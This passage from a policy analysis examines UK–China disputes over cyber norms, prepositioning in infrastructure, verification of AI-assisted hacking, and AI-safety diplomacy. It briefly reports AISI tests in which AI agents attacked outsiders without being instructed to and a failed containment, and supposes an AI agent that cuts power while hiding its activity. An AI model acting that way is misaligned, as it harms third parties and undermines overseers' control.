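The UN also has a convention against cybercrime, which Britain and China both signed in Hanoi in October 2025 and which takes effect after 40 ratifications. Members must make hacking a crime and help each other collect evidence. The convention does not stop governments from hacking, and a state can refuse a request for help that would harm its security. If both countries ratified it, British police could ask their Chinese counterparts for evidence about a contractor such as i-Soon, but the request would probably fail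 because Chinese police forces were among i-Soon's customers.

### What Britain does instead

The British government holds that existing international law applies in cyberspace and that states need to comply with it, not replace it. Two attorneys general, Jeremy Wright in 2018 and Suella Braverman in 2022, set out the details. On this view, a state breaks the law if it uses a cyber operation to coerce another state in its own affairs, for example by disrupting its energy supply or elections. But Britain does not accept that merely entering a foreign network breaks a separate rule protecting sovereignty.

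Under Britain's reading of international law, if Chinese hackers are hiding in a British waterworks' network without disrupting it, they may be doing something hostile and dangerous but not unlawful. The same reading gives Britain's National Cyber Force considerable freedom abroad. China takes a much wider view of sovereignty in cyberspace, which would make many of the intrusions Britain attributes to China unlawful.

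Most of what Britain does with its allies concerns defence. The Five Eyes warning of 22 June 2026, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), carries the names of six agency heads, including Richard Horne. It advises business leaders to expose fewer systems, install fixes faster, replace unsupported technology, control who has access and rehearse for a breach. The agencies wrote that "adversaries" were already using AI, but they named no country and proposed no rules for governments. Chinese diplomats often complain that small groups of countries make rules for everyone else, and China made that complaint about AI in a Security Council debate in December 2024, which Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* summarises. The complaint is hard to apply to the June statement, which mainly gives companies security advice.

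Britain has also used sanctions, including against two Chinese companies in December 2025, and has tried to restrain the market for hacking tools. It and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to address the sale of spyware, exploits and hacking services by companies. In April 2025 more than twenty governments, not including China, backed a voluntary code on how states should regulate, buy and use such products.

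A contractor such as i-Soon resembles the businesses the Pall Mall Process addresses, so its code would matter more if Beijing accepted it. The code would still do little about AI. The engineer who wrote Artex gave it away, and a code for buyers and sellers does not obviously apply to free software. Most of the governments that signed also already claimed to buy and use such tools responsibly.

### New rules or the old ones

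Diplomats have had similar arguments for years. Digital Watch, a Geneva digital policy observatory, describes one discussion about whether the new UN body should concentrate on the 11 norms or write rules for AI-powered operations and prepositioning. Russia has pushed hardest for a treaty. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again stressed legally binding agreements at the July session.

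China's position is milder than Russia's. Mao asked for "new international rules", which could be voluntary, and Shen had wanted to keep the existing framework and add to it. Britain therefore has an option between its own policy and a Russian treaty, although British diplomats may suspect that agreeing to new rules would lead to the treaty.

The best case for new rules is that AI and prepositioning expose gaps in the old ones. The norm on infrastructure covers only intentional damage. If an intelligence service sent an AI agent into a power company's network to copy documents, and the agent shut down a substation while trying to hide its activity, the service could claim to have kept the norm because it did not intend the power cut. AISI's tests, in which agents attacked outsiders without being instructed to, make this example realistic. A new rule could hold states responsible for whatever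 their AI agents do, even when the state did not intend the harm.

Prepositioning is the larger gap. The norm forbids damage and impairment, but an intruder who only keeps a way into a system has caused neither. Prepositioning is Britain's most serious complaint about Chinese hackers, and the norms Britain wants to enforce barely cover it.

Binding rules would also let a victim state take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be illegal, to make another state stop breaking them. When a state ignores a voluntary norm, others may respond only in ways that were already lawful, such as sanctioning companies or expelling diplomats.

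However, a new text would not change the behaviour of a state that denies what it does. Chinese agencies said Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang, and they could still say so under a treaty. Negotiation is also slow. Governments took four years to agree on a permanent place to talk, whereas AISI's hardest cyber range went from unsolved to solved in weeks. The states that would be bound also control the process. *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026), an automatic transcript of the July session, shows that China's delegate objected even to letting the chair choose discussion topics that had wide support, saying this would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting". Having insisted on a veto over the agenda, China will surely insist on one over any finding against itself.

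Small states have their own reason to prefer the existing norms. Kiribati, which depends on a single undersea cable to its capital, told the July session that "we should consolidate before we expand". Its diplomats cannot follow an endless list of topics, and it wants help carrying out what everyone has already agreed.

The case for enforcement instead of new rules is stronger against a general treaty on AI and hacking than against one narrow addition. Some participants in the UN talks have suggested making norms binding for particular sectors. In July, Pakistan proposed that health care, energy and water should be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict", according to another United Nations transcript. A rule that no state may keep hidden access to another's hospitals or waterworks would directly address Horne's main charge, whether or not AI was used to gain that access.

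Such a rule would bind Britain and its allies too. A ban that covered energy would prohibit the reconnaissance of Chinese power grids that American officials were reportedly discussing in March 2026, and it would prohibit similar reconnaissance by China. China's proposed wording would ban only sabotage, and Britain interprets the law as prohibiting only coercion, so both positions leave room for the reconnaissance that each government says it fears from the other side.

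### Checking who keeps the rules

Arms control usually depends on counting things, such as missiles or the machines that enrich uranium, which fill large buildings. Hacking involves very little that inspectors can count, and AI makes this worse. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who watched a ministry delete one copy would not know whether it had others.

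A rule's wording greatly affects how hard it is to check. To prove that a state broke a ban on *AI-assisted* hacking, investigators would have to find the intrusion, identify the state and show that it used AI. If, to take invented figures, they noticed half of all quiet intrusions, convincingly identified the state behind 60 per cent of them, and could show the use of AI in 30 per cent of those identified cases, they would prove 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of breaches. A ban on cutting off a city's electricity would be much easier to check, because nearly everyone notices a power cut and investigators would not need to show that AI caused it. If they could again identify the state in 60 per cent of cases, they would prove about 60 per cent of breaches.

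So if governments want rules they can enforce, they should probably write them about effects and targets and leave AI out. A ban on prepositioning falls between the two examples. Investigators would not have to show that anyone used AI, but they would have to find an intruder who is trying to stay hidden and then argue about the intruder's purpose. Banning all intrusion into certain systems, such as hospital ventilators, would remove that argument because even spying there would break the rule.

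Inspectors could monitor how companies make frontier models more easily than how hackers use them, because making them takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. China's idea of a global system for testing models could work for those that companies publish, since testers can examine any of them. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together without a treaty. But companies may keep stronger versions to themselves, as Moonshot did, and no intelligence service would submit its private tools for testing.

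Deciding who carried out an attack would require a trusted procedure. China says false attributions are common and wants international rules on attribution, and Iran complained in July about "fabricated attribution". RAND researchers suggested in 2017 that independent experts from outside government should investigate major attacks and publish their findings. China would, at least in principle, give their reports more weight than the NCSC's. But without access to governments' secret intelligence, the experts might be unable to decide the most important cases.

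An agreement can sometimes work without much verification, but the one the United States and China made in September 2015 helped for a while at best. Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, a month before Britain and China made a similar agreement. The American security company FireEye then reported that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply. The fall had begun about a year before the American agreement, during a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces and after American criminal charges against Chinese officers. The threat of penalties probably helped as much as the promise did. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

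More modest measures would not need inspectors. The UN keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact after a cyber incident, and EU Cyber Direct thinks one of the new body's likelier early results is to turn that directory into a working crisis line. A British official who found an AI agent in a power company's network could then ask Beijing within the hour whether the agent was Chinese and out of control. Beijing might lie, but the crisis line would do more to prevent the miscalculation that Wang fears than another declaration would. In the same speech, Wang offered the United States a dialogue on cyber security and did not mention Britain.

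### Britain's credibility on AI safety

Mao said the warning would damage Britain's credibility in international work on AI safety. Each country's record of supporting international declarations is one way to test this claim. The table covers the four main AI summits and the three on military AI.

| Declaration | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
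| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Yes | No |

Britain supported six of the seven and China four. Beijing can cite the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about sixty countries accepted. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not properly address national security. Critics thought London was simply following Washington. Either way, the government's stated reason is consistent with an agency warning about AI and national security the following year.

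Two of China's three refusals concerned military AI, which is closer to the subject here. The texts were mild and voluntary, and a government that wants global agreement on limits for AI in conflict between states might have been expected to sign them. But the United States did not sign at A Coruña either, and China may have seen little reason to accept limits that its main rival had rejected.

The Bletchley declaration is the most relevant to Mao's charge. Its signatories wrote that they were especially concerned about frontier AI in fields such as cyber security and biotechnology. By signing it in 2023, China endorsed the same general concern that the NCSC raised three years later, though not the claim that China was the danger.

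A country's reputation in AI safety depends more on whether its technical work is good and fair than on what it signs. Britain does reasonably well on that measure. AISI published an unflattering account of its own failed containment in August. It has also reported that the most dangerous hacking models it has tested are American, which it would be unlikely to do if the British government were trying to discredit Chinese AI. Chinese scientists have also worked with British-backed projects. Zeng Yi, who presented the report on frontier AI risks at Wuzhen, was China's nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after Bletchley.

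Mao's charge would be more convincing if it were about openness. Other governments may reasonably trust AISI, which describes its experiments in detail, more than they trust an intelligence agency that keeps its evidence secret.
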